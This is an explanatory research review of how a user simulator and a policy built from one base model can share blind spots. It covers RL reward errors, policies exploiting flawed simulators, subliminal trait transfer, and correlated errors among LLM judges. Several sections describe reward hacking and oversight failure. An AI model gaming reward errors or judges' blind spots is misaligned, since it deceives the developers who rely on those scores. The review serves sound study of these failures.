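# Shared blind spots when a user simulator and the policy trained against it come from one base model

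## What does it mean for a user simulator and a policy to share a blind spot?

A user simulator is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers use simulators to test assistants and, increasingly, to train them, because conversations with real people cost money, take time and can't be repeated exactly. Researchers call the assistant being trained the policy. A developer can build the simulator and the policy from the same language model or from two closely related ones. The simulator may then miss the policy's faults, and training may produce a policy that scores well in simulation but disappoints real users. Simulated users can also be poor copies of people for reasons unrelated to which model the policy came from, and much of the difficulty in studying shared blind spots is telling these two problems apart.

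### The training loop

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) base their training set-up on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. In one conversation, someone wanted to turn a website into a PDF. The chatbot listed the steps, and the person wrote, "Can you do that for me?" The chatbot apologised that it was only a text-based AI, and the person left.

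To turn such a record into a training exercise, the researchers first have a language model (Alibaba's Qwen3-32B) summarise what the person wanted. This summary becomes the hidden goal, which only the simulator sees, so the policy has to work it out from the messages, as it would with a person. In most versions of the set-up, the conversation starts with the person's own opening message; in the simplest version, the simulator makes one up. Nothing else from the record is used. The policy replies, the simulator writes the next user message based on the goal and the conversation so far, and the two alternate until the simulator produces a marker that ends the conversation or they reach the limit of five rounds.

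Next comes the reward. Two more language models, which act as judges, read the whole conversation along with the hidden goal. Each gives a whole number from 0 to 10 for how well the replies fit the goal, how useful they are and how clear. The average is the reward, and the policy's weights (the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour) then change by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they have earned a high reward. The particular algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, runs the same opening several times, here five, and compares each conversation with the rest of its group:

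$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of conversation $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $s_r$ is its standard deviation. Suppose the five attempts at the PDF request score 9, 8, 8, 8 and 7. The update makes the replies in the first conversation more likely and those in the last less likely. The other three score the average, so their replies are not pushed in either direction. One training step covers 64 openings, or 320 conversations, and a full run covers about 100,000 conversations. People contribute only the opening messages.

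### What the simulator decides

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, a paper from Meta on building simulators for this purpose, write the alternation of turns as

$$y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim u(\cdot \mid c, H_t, y_t)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, produces a reply $y_t$ to the conversation so far, $H_t$. The simulator $u$, whose weights stay fixed, produces the next user message $x_{t+1}$ from the task $c$, the conversation and that reply. Training searches for the $\theta$ that gives the highest expected reward $R(c, \tau)$, where $\tau$ is the complete conversation. The simulator always affects the expected reward through $\tau$, because it writes the user's messages. It affects $R$ directly only if the developers also use it to score the conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and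 colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between generating the user's turns and evaluating the result.

The user simulator's turns determine which situations the policy encounters in training. In the PDF conversation, the person responded to a list of steps by asking the chatbot to do the work itself. This created a new and harder situation, in which the chatbot had to say what it could and could not do. The policy would not have encountered that situation if a simulated user had only thanked it for the steps.

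Even a user simulator that never grades the agent has some say over what counts as finished, because it decides when to end the conversation. *CoVe* (2026), a paper on training customer-service agents that use software tools, prompts the simulated shopper to start with a vague need, add details over several turns, and then say thank you and end the conversation once the agent has "fully met your needs". *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) prints a similar prompt for τ-bench, a widely used test of airline and retail customer service, which tells the simulated customer to stop when the goal in its instructions is satisfied. The model playing the customer determines whether the goal is satisfied.

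Other developers have the simulator rate the assistant explicitly. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators that write a hidden assessment before each user message. The assessment includes a first-person thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instruction, and whether the user's reaction is critical, approving or neutral, with a few words of feedback where there is any. In one example, a simulated user wants help with a browser extension and gets a poor first answer. The hidden rating is 2, with the note "Misunderstood my setup", but the assistant sees only "try something different", so the assessment contains information that the conversation leaves out. Naous and colleagues report that rewards taken from the simulator matched those from separate judges in training and cut the computation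 by more than half, which gives developers a reason to use one model as both simulator and judge.

The simulators learned to write user messages from real people's turns in WildChat, but the logs don't record what those people thought, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read the conversations and supplied the ratings. If Gemini tends to overlook some fault, a simulator trained on its ratings may well learn to overlook it too, even if its messages sound human.

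In the remaining arrangement, the reward comes from outside the simulator. It may come from separate judges, as in the PDF example, or from a mechanical check. τ-bench, for instance, passes or fails the agent by comparing the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the state that a correct solution would leave. This check misses much that customers care about (an agent that asks for the same order number four times can still pass), but those gaps come from what the designers chose to record, not from the agent's model family. Separate judges are themselves language models, so they may come from the same family as the agent. In the set-up of Suh and colleagues, Qwen models summarise the goals, play the user, play the assistant and supply one of the two judges; the other judge is from the French company Mistral. The researchers recognised the risk that a policy might learn its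 judges' biases, and for a later benchmark they switched to judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### How closely two models can be related

A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a developer fits a model's weights to a very large body of text. Post-training is any later training, such as training on example conversations (fine-tuning) or reinforcement learning of the kind just described. A model family, such as Qwen or GPT, is a group of models from one developer that share pretraining data, architecture or weights. So "the same model on both sides" can mean several things.

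In the closest case, the simulator and policy start with identical weights and differ only in their prompts. If the simulator is frozen, the policy begins to diverge from it at the first update. A more distant pair shares a base model but has different post-training. The simulators of Naous and colleagues are related to Google's ordinary Gemma 3 assistants in this way, because they were made by fine-tuning the pretrained Gemma 3 weights, before any assistant training, on the user's side of conversations.

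Models in one family may also come from different generations. Suh and colleagues, for example, paired simulators made from Qwen3 with a policy made from the older Qwen2.5. Their main experiment falls between this case and the previous one, with a 14-billion-weight simulator and a 3-billion-weight policy, both made from Qwen2.5. Models of different sizes cannot have the same weights, but they can share much of their training.

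Two models from different developers can still have overlapping training data. Both will have been trained on much of the same internet text, and developers also train their models on text generated by rival models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, lists models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI among the sources of the simulated customer-service conversations used for fine-tuning. Models with different brand names can also share a base model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) is a further-trained version of Google's Gemma 4, so an experimenter who paired it with a Gemma simulator, thinking the two came from separate families, would be pairing it with the model it was built from.

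One hypothesis is that a simulator and a policy share more blind spots when they come from the same base model, but similar post-training might matter more. A role-playing simulator, which is an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a user, has had similar helpfulness training to the policy, even when the two come from competing companies. A simulator fine-tuned on human turns may share the policy's base model but has had rather different post-training.

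### Three conditions

A shared blind spot is a fault that people would object to, that the policy tends to commit, and that the simulator misses. The word "shared" also implies that the policy's habit and the simulator's omission have the same origin. The simulator misses a fault when its messages do not lead the policy to commit it, or when the fault appears but the simulator's next message contains no complaint or correction and its rating (if there is one) does not fall.

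People's objections are hard to observe. Naous and colleagues cite an analysis by Baumann and others in which users pushed back against assistants 44% of the time, through corrections and interruptions. In their own WildChat data, Gemini classed only about 14% of user turns as critical. The two figures use different data and definitions, and neither includes users who notice that an answer is incomplete and reword their request. To establish that people object to something, researchers generally have to ask them.

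People miss some faults too. The role-playing prompt that Suh and colleagues adopted from earlier work allows for a user who knows little about the subject and "might not notice incorrect statements". If an ordinary customer would accept a wrong refund date, a simulator that accepts it is simulating the customer accurately. Such a fault may do real harm, but catching it requires an expert or a database check, and better simulation would not help.

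In an invented case that fits the definition, a customer-service policy ends every reply with a recap of all it has done so far. Customers find this tiresome by the third message. The simulator, built from the same base model, writes similar recaps when it plays the assistant, and when it plays the customer it ignores them and continues the conversation. By contrast, a simulator might give its name, order number and complaint in its opening message, where most customers would need prompting. This error also makes training easier than real service work, but it is not a shared blind spot, because it doesn't depend on the policy's habits and would have the same effect on a policy from any developer. Ordinary simulator errors can also make training harder, as when the simulator complains about things that people do not mind.

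A simulator can miss the policy's faults simply because it misses nearly all faults. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users are too cooperative in general, and a simulated customer who hardly ever objects will not object to the recaps either. All three conditions then hold, but the common base model is not the reason. The blind spot would point to a common origin if the simulator overlooked faults typical of related models more often than equally annoying faults typical of other models. A low complaint rate alone does not show this difference.

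### Which models developers pair

Training against simulated users is now common enough that a survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), treats it as a separate paradigm. Suh and colleagues call the role-playing assistant model the dominant choice of simulator for training, and Phan and colleagues likewise write that most frameworks for training agents use an off-the-shelf assistant model as the user. Neither statement covers how often that model comes from the policy's own family.

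Three recent papers name both the user simulator and the policy. Suh and colleagues use Qwen models for both, as described. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains two small Qwen3.5 models and, in one of its experiments, uses OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the user. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) trains Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion weights against a frozen DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One pairing within a family and two across developers are far too few to estimate how often the two models share a family. The policies in all three papers are fairly small Qwen models, so the count is not evidence of what the companies behind the best-known assistants do.

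Naming the training simulator is not enough to assess shared blind spots, because the test also uses a simulated user. *MUA-RL* (2025) trains its agent with GPT-4o as the simulated user, then tests it on τ-bench and its successor with GPT-4.1 in that role. The two simulators are different models from the same family, so a fault that GPT-4o habitually lets pass could also get past GPT-4.1.

Developers' own reports can be less specific than the research papers. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes simulating 16 customer-service conversations for every scenario, with models playing both the agent and the customer. Another model checks the results, and the 279,116 successful conversations, which cover 838 subject areas, go into fine-tuning. The report lists six models that worked on "various parts" of this process but does not specify which of them played the customer.

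## How could a shared base model keep a fault from being trained away?

Reinforcement learning can remove a habit only if the habit costs the policy some reward. Suppose that people would give a reply $y$ the score $r_h(y)$, and that the simulated conversation earns it $r_s(y)$. The difference is the simulator's error:

$$r_s(y) = r_h(y) + e(y)$$

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward used in training on human feedback the same way, into true utility and an error term. In a conversation, the value of a reply depends on the turns that follow it, so $r_s(y)$ has to be an average over the continuations the simulator would write, and $r_h(y)$ an average over the continuations people would write. The error therefore covers both a simulator or judge that rates a bad reply too highly and a simulator whose next message gives the bad reply no chance to do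 harm.

### What training does with the error

Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the starting policy, $\pi_0$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_s(y)] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to replies that were unlikely under $\pi_0$. A larger $\beta$ penalises moving away from $\pi_0$ more heavily.

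This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the proof in a few lines. Take the derivative with respect to the probability of each reply, add a constant $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero:

$$r_s(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

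Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_s(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory and statistical physics. It describes the optimum that training moves toward, but real training runs stop before they reach it.

Now compare a flawed answer $F$ with a sound answer $G$. Dividing one probability by the other removes the constant of proportionality:

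$$\frac{\pi(F)}{\pi(G)} = \frac{\pi_0(F)}{\pi_0(G)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_s(F)-r_s(G)}{\beta}\right)$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a simulator that adds 0.2 to both does no harm. The harm comes from $e(F) - e(G)$, which is how much more the simulator overrates the flawed answer than the other one.

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. The starting policy gives $F$ 30% of the time and $G$ otherwise. People score $F$ at 0.2 and $G$ at 0.8, so the starting policy averages 0.62. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy trains against four different simulators, all of which score $G$ correctly at 0.8.

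| Simulator | Its score for F | F after training | Average score from the simulator | Average score from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with people | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Half notices the fault | 0.5 | 2% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Misses the fault | 0.8 | 30% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Prefers the fault | 0.9 | 54% | 0.85 | 0.48 |

For the simulator that half notices the fault, the exponent is −0.3/0.1 = −3, and $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, so the odds of $F$ fall from 3:7 to roughly 1:47. Even this lenient simulator trains nearly all of the fault away. When the simulator misses the fault, the exponent is zero and the odds do not change. GRPO also leaves them unchanged, since replies with equal scores get no push in either direction. The own-simulator score (the policy's result with its training simulator) is then 0.80, the same as for the simulator that agrees with people, so a developer who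 looks only at that score can't tell whether training removed the fault. When the simulator prefers the fault, training makes the policy worse for people while the simulator's average score rises from 0.83 to 0.85.

Harder training does not reduce a fault the simulator misses. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 cuts the half-noticed fault to 0.1% and raises the preferred fault to 76%, but the missed fault stays at 30%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as $\beta$ goes to zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward replies among those the starting policy could already give. If $F$ and $G$ tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions.

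So far, nothing in the formula depends on the source of the error. A simulator that thanks the assistant for everything gives $F$ the same undeserved 0.6 whichever company built it. A common base model matters because it can both make $F$ frequent under $\pi_0$ and make $e(F)$ large. Suppose a policy from another family produces $F$ only 5% of the time and is trained against the same simulator that misses $F$. It also keeps its fault, but it averages 0.77 with people, while the related policy averages 0.62. The simulator's error is identical in both cases, but the related policy scores lower because it produces $F$ more often.

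The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, is weak here. Kwa and colleagues describe it as a way to limit the damage from reward errors by keeping the policy near familiar text, where the reward should be reliable. They prove that it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not very rare, and note that a bounded reward prevents this particular failure. But the human average in the table still falls to 0.48, even though every score lies between 0 and 1. Their positive result for light-tailed errors assumes that the error is independent of true quality. They say this assumption seems not to hold in practice, and a shared blind spot violates it by definition. The penalty also applies only to departures from the starting policy, so it does not discourage a fault that is already there.

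### How the two models could come to agree

Both models might misread the same phrase. Suppose a customer asks a hotel's assistant to move a Friday booking "forward two days". Some people mean Wednesday and some mean Sunday. If both models interpret it as Sunday, the policy books Sunday and the simulated customer, whose hidden goal contains the same phrase, says thank you. The misreading could enter even earlier if a related model writes the hidden goal, as in the set-up of Suh and colleagues. If that model misinterprets what the person wanted, and no later message in the record corrects it, the hidden goal will contain the mistake. A policy that misreads the opening message in the same way will then look correct to every model in the loop. A database check would catch the wrong date if a person had decided which date was right. The shared base model is to blame only if related models misread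 the same sentences more often than unrelated models do, which researchers can measure without simulated users.

The simulator may also never behave in a way that exposes the fault. For example, a policy might lose track of an order when the customer changes their mind halfway through. If the simulated customer only recites a goal from start to finish, they never change their mind, so a policy with this fault earns the same reward as one without it. Suh and colleagues argue that role-playing models behave almost predictably, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Phan and colleagues compiled 13 such behaviours from real conversations, including leaving criteria unstated, shifting requirements gradually and refusing to answer a clarifying question.

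A fault can survive training if the simulator leaves out the situations that expose it, and this can happen without a shared base model. Phan and colleagues held a GPT-5.5 agent fixed and changed only the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real users and in 82.4% to 84.4% when three frontier models played the customer. These three scores are so close that the models appear to leave out mostly the same difficulties. A shared base model would add to the problem only if a simulator were especially likely to leave out situations that models from the same base handle badly. That could happen if the pretraining data had few examples of, say, customers who change their minds, so that the simulator couldn't play such a customer and the policy couldn't deal with one. This is a guess about the training data, and the success rates don't test it.

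Familiar text may itself earn a higher score. The formula makes an odd prediction here. Suppose two replies differ in score only because the judge adds a bonus of $k\log\pi_0(y)$, which favours whatever was likely under the starting policy. The result of training is then

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+k/\beta}$$

With $k$ equal to $\beta$, the exponent is 2, so a fault that began at 70% rises to 84%, while one that began at 30% falls to 16%. A preference for familiar text makes the policy's usual behaviors more common and its occasional ones rarer, whether or not people like them. It would help preserve a habit such as ending every message with a recap, but not a rare lapse.

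Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, observed this sharpening in an extreme case, where the reward was the probability that a judge model assigned to the policy's text. When the judge was the policy's own base model, its scores, excluding the small part due to the trait being studied, correlated almost perfectly with the policy's probabilities (0.98 to 1.00). Training pushed the policy towards its most typical outputs. A judge that gives a mark out of ten need not behave this way, and research on self-preference examines whether it does.

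Finally, a developer may update both models. Phan and colleagues freeze their simulator before training the agent, so the error $e$ doesn't change. But if a developer regularly retrains the simulator on its own conversations with the current policy, the error can grow. When the policy recaps and the simulated customer carries on regardless, the next simulator learns that customers don't mind recaps. Its error on recaps increases, so training discourages the policy's recaps less, and the next set of conversations is even more skewed. This loop doesn't require a common base model, although two models that start with similar habits would have less far to drift. Adding new human conversations to the simulator's training data would interrupt the loop.

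### Errors the policy did not start with

Optimisation can also find errors unrelated to the policy's original habits. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain reply once in 10,000 times, and a simulator mistakenly scores that reply at 1.0 and everything else at 0.8. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the trained policy gives the reply less than 0.1% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 0.02, it does so about 69% of the time. These numbers are also invented, but they show why using a simulator from another family isn't enough to protect against such errors. If that simulator overrates some reply, enough training can still make the policy favour it.

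A robot provides a clean example because its simulator and its policy have no base model in common. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a published system that uses a neural network as the simulator in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. The network predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and joint commands, then uses its own predictions as input for later ones, so the policy trains on predicted motion. Singh rebuilt the network, trained it on recorded episodes released by the system's developers, trained policies in it, and then ran those policies in a separate physics model of the robot.

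The recordings contain 200 seconds of trotting and no falls, and the rebuilt simulators produced a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes. In physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. Despite these falls, three policies from the rebuilt simulators had higher imagined returns (3.79 to 5.13) than a policy from the developers' released simulator (2.07). That policy fell in only 10% of its physics episodes. Even when given the true motion leading up to a real fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in no more than 12% of cases.

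Singh built the physics model and used no real robot, so the audit provides little evidence of how often a robot would fall over in a laboratory. It does show that a policy can exploit a simulator that is accurate on held-out recordings. If few customers in its training logs walked away, a user simulator might fail similarly by continuing conversations that a person would have abandoned.

The failed robot policies' imagined states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the developers' own policy. A penalty on distance targets this kind of failure, though it doesn't guarantee a fix. Singh tried a related remedy, which lowers the reward wherever several copies of the predictor disagree, and got one policy that stood still and another that fell in every episode. A shared blind spot, by contrast, is present at the starting point, where the distance is zero.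 Measuring how often a fault occurs before and after training therefore gives a hint about its source. If the fault was common at the start and its rate hasn't changed, that suggests the simulator misses something the policy always did. If it appeared only late in training, that suggests exploitation. The hint is imperfect, because a fault that the simulator favors will also become more common.

### Could hidden traits pass from the simulator to the policy?

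Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, and called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) summarise the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and use the rest to train a "student" made from the same base model, which isn't told about owls. When the student is then asked for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

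Cloud and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model, as the user simulator and policy do here, although later work has complicated that conclusion. Their theoretical argument was that when teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's output, on any subject, tends to move it toward the teacher.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect comes from LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a shortcut that trains a small add-on to each weight matrix instead of the full matrix. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It was also fragile. In one condition, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Transfer was also weak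 or absent when the add-on was very small or very large. Feng and colleagues dispute this last pattern, because the smallest add-on gave the strongest transfer once they had tuned the learning rate for each size. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible add-on chose the cat 87% of the time, and one with all its weights trained chose it 3% of the time. They attribute this to constraint in general rather than LoRA in particular, because penalties on the size of the update, or more data, had a similar effect. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then produced transfer while training all the weights of a small model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that LoRA is the cause.

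Tang and colleagues also compared versions of small open models that differed in their random initial weights, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. They had to retrain models for the pairs that differed only in initial weights, because the released versions turned out to have the same initial weights. For each kind of pair, they trained many students on a biased teacher's numbers and counted those that favoured the target animal more than any control student did. The first four rows below are for the Pythia series of models.

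| Relation between teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size, same series | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

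Every row is above chance, so no shared property is strictly necessary, but the first row is much higher than the others. Two models of different sizes from one series do about as badly as two models from different series, which suggests that "same family" is too loose a description of what matters for number lists.

Ordinary text can carry traits too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained students on answers to general instructions, written by a teacher that counted letters better than its base model. A student made from the same Qwen base model improved at letter counting by up to 32.5 points, to 59.8%. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family reached only 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, but it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation: the student learns an internal direction that stands in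 for the teacher's trait, and part of that direction is specific to the model.

However, Feng and colleagues discuss a variant in which preferences do cross between model families through filtered prose, probably because the prose keeps faint traces that a careful reader can find. Tang and colleagues also saw no consistent advantage for same-model pairs when they let students write their own text and trained them to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word.

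Whether subliminal learning affects user simulation depends on which text the policy learns to imitate. In the usual training loop, the policy reads the simulator's messages, but the update changes only the probability of the policy's own replies. If the developer leaves user turns out of the loss (the quantity that training reduces) in this way, the policy is not trained to imitate the simulator, so subliminal learning in its original form should not occur.

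It could occur where the policy does train on text that the simulator's model wrote. A developer who fine-tunes on simulated conversations may include the customer's turns in the loss, or may have had the same model write the assistant's turns too. Simulators also sometimes have personality instructions, as the owl-loving teachers did; one prompt that Suh and colleagues used tells the simulated user to be impatient. The coaching method of Phan and colleagues is harder to classify. A coach turns the simulator's private thoughts and next message into notes, and a copy of the agent that can see the notes supplies word-by-word training targets. The simulator's words influence these targets but are not used as targets themselves, and whether a hidden trait could still pass to the policy is an open question.

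Leaving user turns out of the loss does not stop the simulator from influencing the policy through scores, though scores carry less information than text. Kim and Choi gave a judge a preference for one animal and had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers written by a small Llama or Qwen policy. The judge was again the policy's own base model, and the policy saw none of its text. They compared each run with an otherwise identical run whose judge preferred a different animal. After 80 training steps, 17 of the 46 valid combinations of model, judge, list type and animal pair showed a reliable shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small. A shift of 0.035 on their scale, larger than most, changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal the policy named hardly ever changed. In two of the combinations, they removed only the part of the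 reward on which the two judges differed, and the shift disappeared.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found a similar effect when the judge gave the student even less information. Their judge, a copy of the student's Qwen model, only labelled one number list as better and another as worse. Training on these labels raised the student's preference for the judge's preferred animal, and training on the reversed labels lowered it. Both experiments computed the reward or the label from the probabilities the judge assigned to the text. In user simulation, the judge instead reads a conversation and writes a score, which neither experiment tested.

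A KL penalty may not stop hidden traits from transferring either. Feng and colleagues studied a related method that trains on selected preference pairs and found that a larger $\beta$, which holds the student closer to its starting point, made the transfer stronger.

Even so, subliminal learning is at most a secondary source of shared blind spots. It gives a policy traits it did not have, but a policy that inherited its recaps from the base model already has them. It would matter mainly for traits that the simulator or judge has since acquired through its prompt or its own fine-tuning. The two models also have to be very closely related. Kim and Choi found no reliable shift in any combination when they used a judge from the other family, or when they used larger judges with 8 billion weights, including one from the policy's own family. The larger judges had the preference, but it led them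 to favour different lists. In the main experiment of Suh and colleagues, the policy, the simulator and the two judges are four models of different sizes, so subliminal learning would probably have little effect there. A developer who uses one set of weights as both policy and judge has more reason to check for it.

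## Do models of one family make the same mistakes?

Multiple-choice exams are the easiest place to check whether related models make the same mistakes more often than unrelated ones. Every question has a known answer, and public leaderboards already hold hundreds of models' answers to the same questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They did the same for 71 models and 14,042 questions from HELM, Stanford's collection of model tests. They also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of these 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison.

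### The same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. Counting all agreement would be misleading, because accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their errors are independent.

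HELM questions have three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the random rate to 12.7%, and the average pair matched 42.3% of the time. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of HELM pairs matched more often than the random rate. The résumé ratings have no wrong options to match, so the researchers instead correlated the gaps between each model's ratings and the human ones.

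A regression then estimated how much more alike the errors are when two models have something in common.

| | Hugging Face (match rate) | HELM (match rate) | Résumés (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with nothing in common, average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |

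The last row sums the regression's terms for each model's accuracy and for the two accuracies together. On Hugging Face, two models with the same company and architecture would match about 54% of the time, and two with neither in common about 40%. That difference is real, but even the unrelated pair is 27 points above the random rate. On HELM, the unrelated pair is also 27 points above the random rate, and sharing a company adds only 2 points. Accuracy counts for about six times as much there as sharing a company.

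These terms are poor proxies for a shared base model. One company may build its models from several base models over the years, and two developers can separately train models with the same architecture. They also miss unannounced links between models. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, picked the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. If such pairs do have a common origin, the regression treats them as unrelated and underestimates the effect of a common origin. The 60,726 pairs on Hugging Face also come from only 349 models, so the estimates are less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

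Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and attributes much of this agreement to attractive wrong options. People may well choose the same options.

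Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. They had 38 recent models answer the questions of ten benchmarks five times each. For every pair, they estimated how often the two models would give the same wrong answer by coincidence, given each model's error rate and how often the other 36 models chose each wrong option. On a scale where 0 is coincidence and 1 is the maximum, shared errors scored about 0.14, whether or not the two models tended to write answers with similar meanings. The score did vary with a measure based on file compression, which detects similar patterns in how two models string text together. It was 0.167 for the most alike pairs and 0.086 for the least alike. Tempting wrong options therefore don't explain all of the agreement. Some of the remainder may come from questions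 that are hard for every model, since the estimate assumes that the two models fail independently on each question.

A comparison with human errors would be more useful than either baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides a rough one for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while earlier research typically puts the correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The people answered different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the models' errors were still far more correlated than people's usually are, even though the models come from rival companies.

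### When one model marks another's answers

Shared errors matter for training if they lead a judge to accept wrong answers. Kim and colleagues tested a simple version of this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. A model then gets credit whenever it matches the judge, even if both are wrong, and loses credit when it is right and the judge is wrong. The error in its measured accuracy is therefore

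$$\text{inflation} = P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60, and that both are right on 55. The judge wrongly marks down the 5 answers that only the weaker model got right. Both models miss another 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 5 of those, as expected by chance with four options, the judge wrongly credits 5 answers and reports the correct total of 60%. At HELM's average match rate, they give the same wrong answer on 9, and the judge reports 64%. A closely related model that matched the judge on 14 would get 69%.

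In the real data, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and some overestimated models from their own company by much more. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because they couldn't recognise a right answer to a question they had got wrong. In simulated training, a judge that relies on its own knowledge would reward the policy's false statements wherever its knowledge has the same errors.

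A judge that reads a whole reply might still notice a mistake it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges of this kind. They first needed a measure of how similar two models are, and built one called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

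The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer according to the probabilities it gives the options, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the figure for two independent models of the same accuracy. When every question has $k$ options, it is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{k-1}$$

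where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Two models that each average 0.8 on four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is 0.28. Unlike the match rate of Kim and colleagues, it also takes account of how confident each model was.

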